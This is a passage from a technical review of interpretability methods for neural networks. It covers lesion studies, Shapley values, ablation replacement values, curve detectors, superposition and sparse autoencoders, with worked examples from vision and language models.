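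The random networks' responses could also be used to detect faces. A separate classifier trained on the 465 face-selective positions distinguished faces from other pictures almost as well as one trained on the whole layer. Positions selective for the other categories worked about as well. The classifier did all the learning, so the result shows only that the networks' responses contained the information needed to detect faces.

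Training did not simply add face-selective positions. Baek and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of images and compared them with untrained ones:

| Training images | Face-selective positions in ten networks | Strength of the preference for faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | – |
| ImageNet classes without recognizable faces | 2,452 | Weaker than untrained |
| ImageNet | 3,561 | Weaker than untrained |
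| ImageNet with added face images | 3,585 | Stronger than untrained |

Even after training with added faces, fewer positions were face-selective than before, though their preference for faces was stronger and they supported better face detection. The number of selective units is a poor measure of how much a network has learned about a category.

Whether untrained networks contain such units depends on the criterion. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports category-selective units in trained networks, including a vision transformer, but not in untrained ones. It used a far stricter threshold, roughly p < 10⁻¹¹, and required units to prefer the category over every other category in the set. The two results are compatible if untrained networks have many weak preferences and training produces strong ones.

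### Networks trained without faces

Units can also become selective for a category when a network is trained on other things. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every ImageNet picture in which a face-detection program or either of two people found a face, including the faces of monkeys and apes and human-like faces in cartoons, artwork and other objects. They dropped the categories with too few pictures left and trained an AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 images in 736 categories.

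They then looked for face-selective units in the last convolutional layer, this time counting each filter once. To qualify, a unit had to respond significantly more to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object. They also trained new classifiers on the layer's activations to test what information about faces it contained:

| | Ordinary AlexNet | AlexNet trained without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective units | 4 | 2 |
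| Average response to faces, relative to the next-best category | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Faces correctly classified as faces | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |

Five more networks trained without faces each developed one or two face-selective units, so the result did not depend on a single training run. Xu and colleagues suggest that networks can combine features learned from other objects to represent faces. However, the units were not equivalent to those in the ordinary AlexNet, where the two most face-selective units responded more to upright faces than to inverted ones, as face-selective regions in people do. In the network trained without faces, the difference between upright and inverted faces was not significant.

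Here too, separate classifiers had learned from pictures of faces, so the accuracies show only that the network's features are useful for recognizing faces. The network was also trained on only about half as many images as the ordinary one, so the absence of faces from its training images may not explain every difference between the two.

Face-selective units can arise with random weights or from training on other objects, so finding one is not evidence that a network recognizes faces or that the unit helps it do so. The strength of the preference is more informative, because exposure to faces seems to increase it. A researcher who finds face-selective units in a trained network can run the same test on untrained copies and on copies trained without faces. A much stronger preference in the original network would suggest that experience with faces shaped the units.

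## Testing lesion inference where the mechanism is known

When a lesion lowers a network's accuracy on bedrooms, researchers can't check what they conclude from it, because nobody knows how the network actually recognizes bedrooms. They can check conclusions from lesions in a machine that engineers designed and understand. If lesions lead to wrong conclusions about such a machine, they can also do so about a network.

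### A microprocessor running three games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An early Atari game console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The simulation computes the state of every transistor at every moment.

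The "behaviors" were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording lesioned one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, so that it stayed on. They then checked whether the processor still drew each game's first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | About 1,565 |

The 186 transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that have nothing to do with any particular game. By the usual logic of lesion studies, though, each is necessary for one game and not for the others, so one might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". Perhaps only one game fails because only that game, while starting up, performs a calculation that the fault spoils. The fault might also disrupt a different game, or a later moment in the same game.

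Recording from the transistors was also misleading. A few switched on and off at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. Jonas and Kording show five of these, none of which is directly related to pixel brightness, as they know from the chip's design. They suggest that the apparent relationship reflects differences between stages of the game. So a transistor could switch most often after bright pixels and be necessary for only one game without being "the transistor that draws bright pixels in Space Invaders".

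Larger lesions can help label a part's function more accurately without explaining how the part works. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* tells a parable in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and picks out those with only a video problem. Their damage overlaps at the video card, so she correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video. She still doesn't know how it produces a picture. Jonas and Kording make the same point about removing the console's whole graphics chip.

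### Objections to the comparison

A processor is a general-purpose machine. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, not in the processor's wiring, so no transistor could be specific to the game. But training adjusts a network's weights to its classes, so a unit specific to dogs is at least possible. The experiment shows that a selective lesion effect doesn't establish a specific role, but it doesn't show that such roles never exist.

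The processor is also far less redundant than a large network. About 44% of its transistors are necessary for all three games, whereas the worst single lesion in AlexNet reduced overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Lesions can therefore lead researchers to overstate a part's role in the processor, but in a network they often make an important part look useless.

Another objection is that the test was crude, because Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a game's first frame appeared, and nobody played the games. They agree that lesions would reveal more if the processor repeated a single arithmetic operation, but they reply that neuroscientists rarely find a behavior that depends on only one kind of computation. This reply is weaker for vision networks, because researchers can choose any images and measure every unit.

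Jonas and Kording also accept that brains differ from processors. Neurons are noisy and have far more inputs than transistors, and brains evolved rather than being designed by engineers. But most of these differences should make the processor easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time, and allows any intervention.

### FlyHack and the fly's visual wiring

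In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested claims about mechanisms in flyvis, a system closer to a vision network. Flyvis models 64 types of cell in the fruit fly's visual system, and a map of the fly's neurons determines which types connect. The model learned its remaining 734 parameters while being trained to estimate how a scene is moving. Its creators released 50 trained models, which share this wiring but differ in these parameters.

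Unlike the processor Jonas and Kording studied, flyvis is only partly understood, so Dhawan had no complete account to compare the results with. But Dhawan could lesion every cell type or class of connection, and biologists have identified two groups of cells, T4 and T5, as important for detecting motion. Dhawan could therefore make clear predictions, and wrote them into the experiment scripts before running the experiments, though without an outside timestamp. Dhawan also reports the predictions that failed.

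There were two main measures, each with a score from 0 to 8 and a pass mark of 6:

- **Behavior.** The lesioned model sees eight clips of moving stripes. It passes a clip if the direction it estimates is within 45 degrees of the intact model's, the estimated speed signal is between half and twice as large, and its activity does not run out of control.
- **Tuning.** Dhawan records from the eight subtypes of T4 and T5 directly. A subtype passes if its preferred direction is within 45 degrees of its preference in the intact model and it is at least half as selective for direction.

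| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Silencing T4 and T5 lowers the behavior score to 2 or less in every model. | True of 40 of 50 models |
| The motion pathway known from anatomy, working alone, passes the tuning test in at least 7 of 10 models. | True of 1 of 10, and 4 of all 50 |
| Random sets of cell types have a median tuning score of 3 or less. | Confirmed, with a median of 0 |
| A step-by-step search finds a set of cell types that passes the tuning test, with at most 10 additions, in at least 7 of 10 models. | True of 6 of 10 |
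| A similar search finds a set of connections that passes the behavior test with at most 30 additions. | No model passed, even with 60 |

The claim that motion estimates depend on T4 and T5 holds for most models, but two still passed the behavior test without them. Even the 40 clear cases have two possible explanations. Silencing T4 and T5 might disrupt the circuit, or it might only remove some of the usual input to the last stage, which produces the final estimate. That stage takes direct input from 34 cell types, and eight of them are T4 and T5 subtypes.

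The results also partly support the anatomical pathway. It beat all 20 random sets of the same size in 35 of the 50 models, so it contains cell types that matter, but it is rarely enough by itself. Dhawan then searched for sets that are enough, allowing up to 15 additions, and succeeded in 25 models. One cell type, Mi1, appeared in all 25 sets, while the others varied. The search succeeded in six of the first ten models, but only two of those six sets also produced responses of roughly normal strength, a difference the tuning test alone would not have shown.

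Dhawan also measured the effect of removing each of the 604 classes of connection in ten models. A list of single-lesion effects doesn't show how the parts work together, and even this complete list did not yield a small working circuit. When Dhawan kept only the classes with the largest effects and set the rest to zero, a typical model needed 320 of them to pass the behavior test.

Similar behavior is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In the reverse-phi illusion, a moving pattern flips between dark and bright at each step and appears to move backward. Many flyvis models reversed their estimates at some speeds, but so did ordinary convolutional networks that Dhawan trained on the same task.

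Many of the studies of classifiers examined one or a few trained networks. The comparison of 50 models suggests that their findings about which parts a network depends on may not hold for other networks with the same structure and task.

### Redundancy and the Shapley value

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two units' activations, and both are 1 for some image. Removing one unit leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. *Methods matter* describes a similar case in the brain, where either of two regions can trigger rapid eye movements. Animals have only temporary trouble making these movements after losing one region, but lasting trouble after losing both.

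Multi-site lesion analysis deals with redundancy by removing units in many combinations. It often summarizes the results with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Start with all the units removed, restore them one at a time in some order, and note how much each one adds to the output. A unit's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

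Here n is the number of units, S is the set of units restored before unit i, and v(S) is the output when only the units in S are intact. In the example, the unit restored first adds 1 to the output and the other adds 0. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the intact output and the output with every unit removed. This is useful for sharing out credit, but very different mechanisms can give the same shares:

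| Output | Loss from removing one unit | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger activation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The average activation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The smaller activation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first case each unit backs up the other, and in the last both are needed. Shapley values alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers who report only those values leave out the separate lesion results that show how the units are organized.

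The method also takes a lot of computation. Twenty units have 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of intact and removed units, and the 512 units of a single VGG-16 layer have more than 10¹⁵⁴. A common shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. In the two-unit example, 100 random orders give an estimate with a standard error of 0.05. For 512 units, even 1,000 orders require running the test images through about half a million lesioned versions of the network.

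Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to several kinds of network in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* Kording, who co-wrote the microprocessor study, was also on the team. The team first trained networks with a hidden layer of 200 units to recognize handwritten digits, sometimes with a penalty on large weights and sometimes without.

When training included a penalty, removing the 40 units with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect. Without a penalty, removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50%, and removing the other 160 lowered it slightly. The penalties had made the network rely on fewer units, so here too training changed what a lesion can reveal.

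In these experiments, the average size of a unit's weights was almost unrelated to its importance (its Shapley value) when the network was trained without a penalty and had about 50 hidden units, just enough for the task. The relation was stronger in larger networks and in networks trained with a penalty.

Dixit and colleagues found more direct evidence of redundancy in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy on a set of school math problems by only 14%. Removing a single important expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the 40 most important reduced it to zero.

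In a network that generates faces, each filter's contribution to every pixel was calculated. Filters in the first layer contributed to larger facial features, and filters in later layers contributed to edges and textures. This reverses the order in a classifier, as one would expect, because a generator starts with a code and produces an image.

Another limitation of Shapley values is that much of a unit's score comes from badly damaged networks. When units are restored in random order, on average half of the others are still missing when a given unit returns. Activations in these damaged networks may be quite unlike those that ordinary images produce in the intact network. A unit can score highly because it is useful in damaged networks, even if the intact network hardly relies on it.

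### Compensation and off-target effects

The rest of the system can also respond to the damage. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) show how misleading this can be in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They studied the courtship song of zebra finches, which depends on a brain area called HVC that receives input from another area, Nif.

When researchers silenced Nif in five birds with muscimol, the drug used in the macaque experiment on face patches, the birds' song lost its normal structure. It resembled the babbling of young birds, or the song of adults without a working HVC. Injections just above Nif did not have this effect. By the usual reasoning, these results show that Nif is necessary for the song.

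Yet birds with permanent damage to Nif sang almost normally when they started singing again two days later. They had not practiced, so they could not have relearned the song. To find out what had happened, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds where the damage was nearly complete, activity in HVC dropped at once, then recovered along with the song. By the third day, the remaining difference in HVC's activity was no larger than normal drift in the recordings.

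The likely explanation is that HVC produces the song's timing itself but needs enough input to work. Suppose a neuron in HVC fires when its total input exceeds 3, and it receives 2 from its neighbors at the right moment in the song and a steady 2 from Nif. Without Nif the total is 2, so the neuron stays silent. If its threshold then drops to 1, it fires at the right moment again, even without Nif. Otchy and colleagues built a computer model of HVC in which such adjustments restored the song.

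They found the same conflict in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex with a drug disrupted the movement, but rats with permanent lesions there could still perform it. One rat that underwent both procedures performed badly with the drug but normally ten days after the lesion.

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that recovery can occur either because the damaged area was never directly involved or because another area took over its function. In the finches, the behavior alone could not distinguish between these explanations, but the lack of practice and the recordings from HVC support the first.

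An ordinary lesion in a network resembles the drug more than the permanent damage, because the network's weights don't change after the lesion. A large drop in accuracy might therefore mean only that later layers no longer received their usual level of input. Retraining the remaining weights is closer to the birds' recovery, but it lets the network learn a new solution, so it has the same ambiguity.

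Networks can compensate for a lesion even without retraining. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed an attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) from a language model, another attention layer had a larger effect on the output and made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in several models after researchers removed smaller components, but it was incomplete and varied from case to case.

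Some of this repair may be an arithmetic effect of normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that the 2024 work attributes part of the repair to this step. Suppose two components each add 3 to the evidence for an answer, making 6, while everything else in the layer amounts to 8 in an unrelated direction. The overall size is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the rescaled evidence is 0.6. Removing one component leaves evidence of 3 and reduces the overall size to about 8.5. The rescaled evidence is then about 0.35, which is more than half of 0.6, so the lesion appears slightly less damaging even though no other component has taken over the work.

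Vision transformers also use this kind of normalization, so the same effect can occur in them. In a trained convolutional classifier, however, batch normalization usually rescales by fixed amounts that a lesion does not change.

*The Hydra Effect* describes an implication for earlier lesion studies, including the one by Morcos and colleagues. If other components are more likely to compensate when an important one is removed, a small lesion effect is poor evidence that the removed component is unimportant. Researchers also have to measure how activations change in later layers.

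### The choice of replacement value

The measured damage also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two causes of damage. The first is deletion, the loss of information about the image, and only this damage shows how much the network relied on the unit. The second is spoofing, the insertion of false information, which can make the network treat the image as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

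A made-up unit illustrates the difference. Its activation is 0 for every cat and 10 for every dog, and the images are half cats and half dogs. The next layer outputs "cat" when the activation is below 4, "dog" when it is above 6, and "fox" in between.

| Replacement | Value | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 0 or 10 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 50% |
| The unit's mean | 5 | 0% |
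| Its activation for a random image | 0 or 10 | 50% |
| The best constant | Below 4 or above 6 | 50% |

Without information from the unit, the network can do no better than 50%. Replacing the unit's activation with its mean, 5, reduces accuracy to 0% because the unit never takes that value and the next layer responds to it with a wrong answer. For other units, the mean is safer than zero. If a unit's activation stays between 9 and 11, replacing it with 10 changes little, while zero is far outside its normal range.

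Li and Janson propose always using the best constant, which they call optimal ablation. If M(x) is the intact network's output for image x, and M(x, a) is its output with the unit fixed at a, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L\big(M(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

where L measures how much the two outputs differ and the average runs over the images of interest. No replacement that ignores the image can do less damage on average. A fixed value can't beat the best fixed value by definition, and a random value does as much damage as the average of the fixed values it is drawn from. Any damage beyond the minimum must therefore come from spoofing.

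They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, a small language model, using sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as replacing the output with zero, and 33% as much as replacing it with its mean. So most of the damage that the usual methods measured came from spoofing. Optimal ablation does not remove spoofing entirely, since any constant may still convey some information, and researchers have to search for a new constant for each component and task.

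In these results, setting units to zero generally did more harm than setting them to their means. Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in their convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. As they fixed more units, accuracy fell faster when they used the units' means than when they used zero. This is surprising at first, because replacing units with their means leaves the average input to the next layer unchanged. Morcos and colleagues remark only that fixing a unit at a value far from its usual activations would probably do severe damage.

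This is probably because zero was an ordinary value for their units. The networks set negative sums to zero, so a unit that detects something rare outputs zero for most images, and the next layer was trained with zero as its usual input from that unit. The unit's mean activation may be a weak positive value that few images produce, like the 5 in the example.

They may have added to the problem by taking a separate mean for each position in the feature map. A unit that normally responds strongly in one or two places would then respond weakly almost everywhere, as if traces of its preferred pattern covered the whole image. With many units fixed this way, the next layer receives weak evidence for many things at once, a combination that no photograph produces. To test this explanation, one could compare the damage for units that are often at zero and units that rarely are. The components of GPT-2-small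 can output positive or negative values, so zero may not be typical of them, which would explain the opposite result.

FlyHack shows how much the choice of replacement affects conclusions about particular parts. For each model, Dhawan made three lists of the 20 most important classes of connection, one replacing the signal with zero, one with a mean from other clips, and one with the signal from a different stimulus. On average, only five or six classes were on all three lists.

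Replacement values can also leak the answer to the model. In one of Dhawan's tests, the replacement was a mean taken from the same clip the model was being tested on, so it still carried information about that clip. A search then found tiny sets of connections that seemed to reproduce the model's behavior in 16 of 20 cases. In 13 of those 16, the set contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so the information about what was moving came from the replacement values rather than the connections.

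### Predicting effects on intermediate quantities

Better replacement values and more combinations of lesions give a more accurate measure of how much a part matters. To establish its causal role, researchers also have to say what operation it performs and predict what else should change, as Hu and colleagues recommend.

Suppose a fault in the processor blocks the carry from the lowest binary digit in an adder. Sums of two odd numbers should then come out 2 too low (5 + 3 would give 6), and all other sums should be correct. The error should be the same in every game, and copying a number should still work. If the errors follow this pattern, the damaged part helps carry a digit. A failure to start Donkey Kong would be consistent with many other faults.

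Otchy and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in the finches. If silencing Nif ruins the song by disturbing HVC, HVC's activity should change when Nif is lost and recover along with the song. They found both effects, and the extent of the damage to Nif closely matched the change in HVC. Similarly, Prince and colleagues silenced face units in early layers of a network and found that later activations fell mainly for faces.

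If a unit helps a network recognize dogs by detecting fur, removing it should change activations inside the network as well as the network's answers. Later units that combine fur with other features of dogs should become less active when fur is visible, but not when a raincoat hides it. Units that detect wheels should stay nearly the same. Putting back the unit's activation from the intact network should restore the later units and the answer "dog". If the wheel units change as much as the units that use fur, or the later units stay the same while the answer changes, the proposed role is wrong or incomplete, however large the drop in accuracy on dogs.

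## Combining activation, lesion and weight evidence in features and circuits

To establish a unit's role, researchers have to know what activates it, how the network computes that activation, and what later layers do with it. No single method covers all three. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) made one of the most thorough attempts to combine methods in *Curve Detectors*, spending months on ten units of Inception-V1.

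### Ten units that respond to curves

The ten units are in layer 3b, a few steps into the network. The network was trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, not to find curves. Cammarata and colleagues claim that the units respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany curves, and that they do so across many sizes, colors and textures. They also claim that the units have no important second function and that together they cover curves at all angles.

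Every image that the researchers synthesized for these units showed curves, even when they added a diversity term. Since synthetic images show only the peak of a unit's activation, they also studied the whole range for one unit, number 379. They used the weighted sum that the unit computes before the network replaces negative values with zero, so they could see what suppresses the unit as well as what activates it:

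| Weighted sum | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the synthetic image |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly misaligned or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

Many of the images that activate the unit most show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might call it a clock detector. The researchers used the weights to find out which part of each image mattered. The unit's sum is

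$$s = \sum_i w_i a_i + b$$

where a_i is the activation of unit i in the previous layer, w_i is the weight on it and b is a constant. Each product w_i a_i is therefore an exact share of the sum. For each photograph, they synthesized an image from the earlier units with the largest shares. These images showed curves, which suggests that the unit responds to the clock's rim.

One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations. He labeled each one as a curve at the unit's angle, an imperfect curve, a curve at a clearly different angle, or no curve. The labels corresponded well to different levels of activation. But strong activations are rare, and when the researchers weighted the labels by how common each activation level is in ImageNet, most images labeled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all. They attribute this partly to labeling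 errors and to the rarity of clear curves, so they did not calculate what share of curves the unit detects.

Instead, they calculated how much each kind of image adds to the unit's average activation. An activation of 500 in 0.1% of cases adds 0.5 to the average, as much as an activation of 10 in 5% of cases. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's activation. The other 45% comes from photographs in which the labeler saw no matching curve. Images synthesized from the weights showed faint curves in many of these photographs, and the labeler had begun to see afterimages, so he may well have missed some. But these synthetic images depend on earlier units that respond to lines and small curves, so they could look curved whatever the photograph contains. A second person who also doesn't know the activations could check the photographs themselves for faint curves.

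Drawings provide better evidence of what the units respond to, because the researchers control everything in them. Simple drawn curves raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Drawn angles activated the units less, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. When they rotated a curve, each unit responded around its own preferred orientation, and as one unit's response faded, the next unit's grew.

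The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's angle or curvature sometimes changed a unit's activation by several standard deviations, so the units are less stable than the name "curve detector" suggests. The ten units also leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of angles. Other units, which respond to curves at two angles, help to fill these gaps. The curve units also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel. Cammarata and colleagues list several possible reasons for this response but favor none of them, so it remains unexplained even in units studied this closely.

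### A curve detector built by hand

A sequel by the same team, *Curve Circuits* (2021), examines how the network builds these units. Rohin Shah summarizes it in the Alignment Newsletter. The first layers contain striped edge filters. Later units combine these into rough lines, then into lines and small curves, and finally into the curve units of layer 3b. At each step, a unit has positive weights for earlier units whose preferred lines or curves run along its own curve. The ten detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, as are many of the units that feed them. Understanding one copy therefore largely explains the rest, and Shah estimates that this cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

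To test the account, one of the researchers set the weights of a new set of curve detectors by hand, without looking at the originals. This involved around 50,000 parameters, less than 1% of the 6.8 million in Inception-V1. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial units approximate the learned ones on drawn curves with a range of sizes and angles. According to Shah, they were less robust to colors and textures than the originals.

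This is a more demanding test than predicting an activation from a set of pictures, because the researchers had to specify the computation itself. It shows that the proposed steps are enough to produce responses to drawn curves, but not that the network computes its responses only in this way. The difference on colors and textures shows that the account leaves out part of what the learned units do, which matters for ordinary images because photographs are full of color and texture.

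A match on drawings also doesn't show whether later layers could use the artificial units. To test that, a researcher would compare the network's accuracy when it is intact, when the ten original units are removed, and when the artificial ones replace them. Suppose these accuracies are 70%, 66% and 69%. The replacement would then have recovered three quarters of the loss. If removing the ten units hardly changed accuracy, perhaps because of redundancy, the comparison would show little, and the researcher would have to measure activations in later layers instead.

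### Units that respond to unrelated things

Curve detectors are a favorable case, and Cammarata and colleagues say that not every unit is meaningful. *Zoom In*, an essay from the same project, proposes that the basic elements of a network are features, which correspond to directions. It treats single units as a convenient special case that fails when units are polysemantic. It calls connected features and the weights between them a circuit, and presents these claims as speculative.

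A network may have a reason to make units polysemantic. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Three features can share two units whose values may be negative:

| Feature | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Windows | −0.5 | −0.87 |

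To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the two values by that feature's row and adds the results. If the image contains only fur, the reading is 1 for fur and −0.5 for each other feature, and replacing negative values with zero removes the errors. If fur and wheels are both present, their readings each drop to 0.5. The arrangement works well only if few features are present at once. Unit B is polysemantic, since its extremes correspond to wheels and windows, but the layer as a whole distinguishes the three features.

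It isn't always obvious which units are polysemantic. In a later layer of Inception-V1, Cammarata and colleagues found a unit that seemed to respond to upward curves and to curves at two other angles. Photographs from the dataset showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Shah describes a unit in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider", which look very different but share an obvious theme.

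CLIP can often recognize photographs of San Francisco, but according to Shah, the researchers who studied its units found none for San Francisco. The network did not seem to combine "California" with "city" either. The network must contain the information, but a catalog of units would not show where.

### Random directions and the choice of units

If features are directions, units might be no more meaningful than any other directions. Christian Szegedy and colleagues raised this possibility in 2013. They reported that the images with the highest values along a random direction seem to have as much in common as the images that most strongly activate a single unit.

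In later tests of network dissection, researchers rotated a layer at random, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues did for their lesions, and found that the original units matched nameable concepts better than the rotated directions did. Hu and colleagues summarize such results by calling the interpretability of units "basis-dependent", meaning that it depends on which set of directions a researcher examines.

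The two results can both be true, because one concerns a few extreme images and the other a unit's agreement with a concept over many images. A few units with unusually high peaks may determine a random direction's top images. Suppose the direction gives each of 100 units a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If one unit has a positive weight and reaches 80 on certain pictures of dogs, it adds 8 to the direction's value, while a unit that never exceeds 30 can add at most 3. If no other unit exceeds 30, those pictures are likely to rank highest. For most other images, the direction's value sums 100 small contributions with no common theme.

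We might also expect units to be special because, in many networks, the function that replaces negative values with zero acts on each unit separately, so it affects units differently from mixtures of them. This reason is weaker for the values that a transformer passes from one block to the next, since no such function acts on them individually. In either case, as with the rotated lesions, units can outperform random directions without being the best directions to study.

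### Sparse autoencoders in vision models

Colin and colleagues found the directions for their tests on people with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations from a few directions, or features, at a time. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, describe a standard version. If **a** is the list of activations in a layer, the autoencoder computes a list of feature activations **h** and a reconstruction **â**:

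$$h = \max\left(0,\; W_E^\top (a - b) + c\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b$$

W_E and W_D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each row of W_D is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the average over images of

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activations so that most of them stay at zero. The list h is usually longer than a, so there can be more features than units in the layer. De Santis and colleagues use up to four times as many features as units.

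The penalty also distorts the reconstruction. Suppose only one feature is present, with a true strength of 3, and λ is 1. The autoencoder then minimizes (3 − h)² + h, which is smallest at h = 2.5. It underestimates the feature because a smaller h reduces the penalty.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the early layers that Cammarata and colleagues had studied. The autoencoder found curve features at some of the angles missing from the original set. At least some units that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to interpretable features. This supports the view that combinations of units represented part of the curve family. The result is easier to judge than most because the earlier work had already identified the gaps.

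### Naming a feature and testing the name

Features, like units, need labels. De Santis and colleagues used a language model that accepts images to propose a short name for a feature. They gave the model ten photographs that strongly activate the feature, with the important regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Five of the non-activating photographs were random, and five were chosen to resemble the activating ones as closely as possible. The similar photographs help the model distinguish, say, "striped fur" from "fur".

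They call such a name "only a hypothesis" and consider it difficult to validate. They wanted to build a new classifier that first predicts named concepts and then uses only those predictions to choose a class. The language model marked which images contained each named concept, and they trained a new layer to predict those marks rather than using the autoencoder's features as the concepts. Half of the images in each set did not activate the feature, and the other half normally came from the top 5% of the images that did, so a name can pass this step while missing what the feature's weaker activations have in common.

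High accuracy doesn't show that the concept names are correct either. De Santis and colleagues cite work showing that classifiers of this general type can reach similar accuracy when random words replace the concepts. The predictions for each word can carry information about the class that is unrelated to the word's meaning.

Ablation tests a name more directly. To remove feature j from an image's activations, a researcher can subtract its contribution and leave everything else as it was:

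$$a' = a - h_j d_j$$

where d_j is the feature's row of W_D. Subtracting from the original activations avoids adding the reconstruction error to the lesion. As with the fur unit, removing a feature labeled "whiskers" should lower the score for "cat" only when whiskers are visible, and removing other features of similar strength should not have the same effect.

A more common measure concerns all the features together. It asks how much of the network's performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations:

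$$\text{recovered} = 1 - \frac{L(\hat{a}) - L(a)}{L(0) - L(a)}$$

L is the classification loss, and L(0) is the loss with the whole layer set to zero. If the loss is 1.0 in the intact network, 1.3 with the reconstruction and 7.0 with zeros, the score is 0.95. The score is nearly perfect even though the loss has risen by 30%, because the comparison is with a network that has lost an entire layer. De Santis and colleagues used the measure to discard as many rarely active features as they could without lowering the score by more than about 1%. This group ablation shows that the network can do without the discarded features, but not that the names given to the remaining features are right.

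### Features that change between training runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer can find different features. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper which found that individual features may be unstable across training runs, while the groups of directions they span are reproducible. They also point out that a sparse autoencoder is only one possible way to divide a layer's activity. Units also differ between separately trained networks, but here the network stays the same and only the autoencoder changes.

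If an autoencoder has room for another feature, its training objective can favor one that combines two others, even if later layers treat those two separately. Suppose a layer represents "dog" and "grass" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and an image contains both at strength 1. With a separate feature for each, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single "dog on grass" feature that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at a strength of only √2, or about 1.4. The number of features, the weight given to the penalty and the starting point of training can all affect which features the autoencoder learns.

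Ablation alone does not resolve this problem. Removing "dog on grass" would probably make the network worse at recognizing dogs on lawns, as the label implies, but so would removing the separate "dog" feature found by another autoencoder. Researchers can train several autoencoders and rely on features that recur, or remove the whole group of directions that the runs share. Removing the whole group gives a more reproducible lesion but a less specific label.

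### Pruned circuits for a category

Other researchers test how few of the network's own connections are needed for a category. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes pruning connections in AlexNet and scoring how well the remaining circuit did the job of the category's original output unit. Half of the circuits needed no more than 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned score. Andrade (2025) used a stricter standard and checked the circuits on new images, where they kept an average of 90.9% of the unpruned network's accuracy.

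A small circuit can score highly without being faithful to the full network. In the AlexNet study, the score often rose as the researchers pruned, with a median peak of 188% of the original. A circuit that scores so far above the full network is doing something different. The researchers suggest that the full network has to use inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. If so, pruning removes some of the interactions that an explanation of the full network should include. The proportion of circuitry shared between categories also ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%, so almost all of "the circuit for dogs" may also serve other categories.

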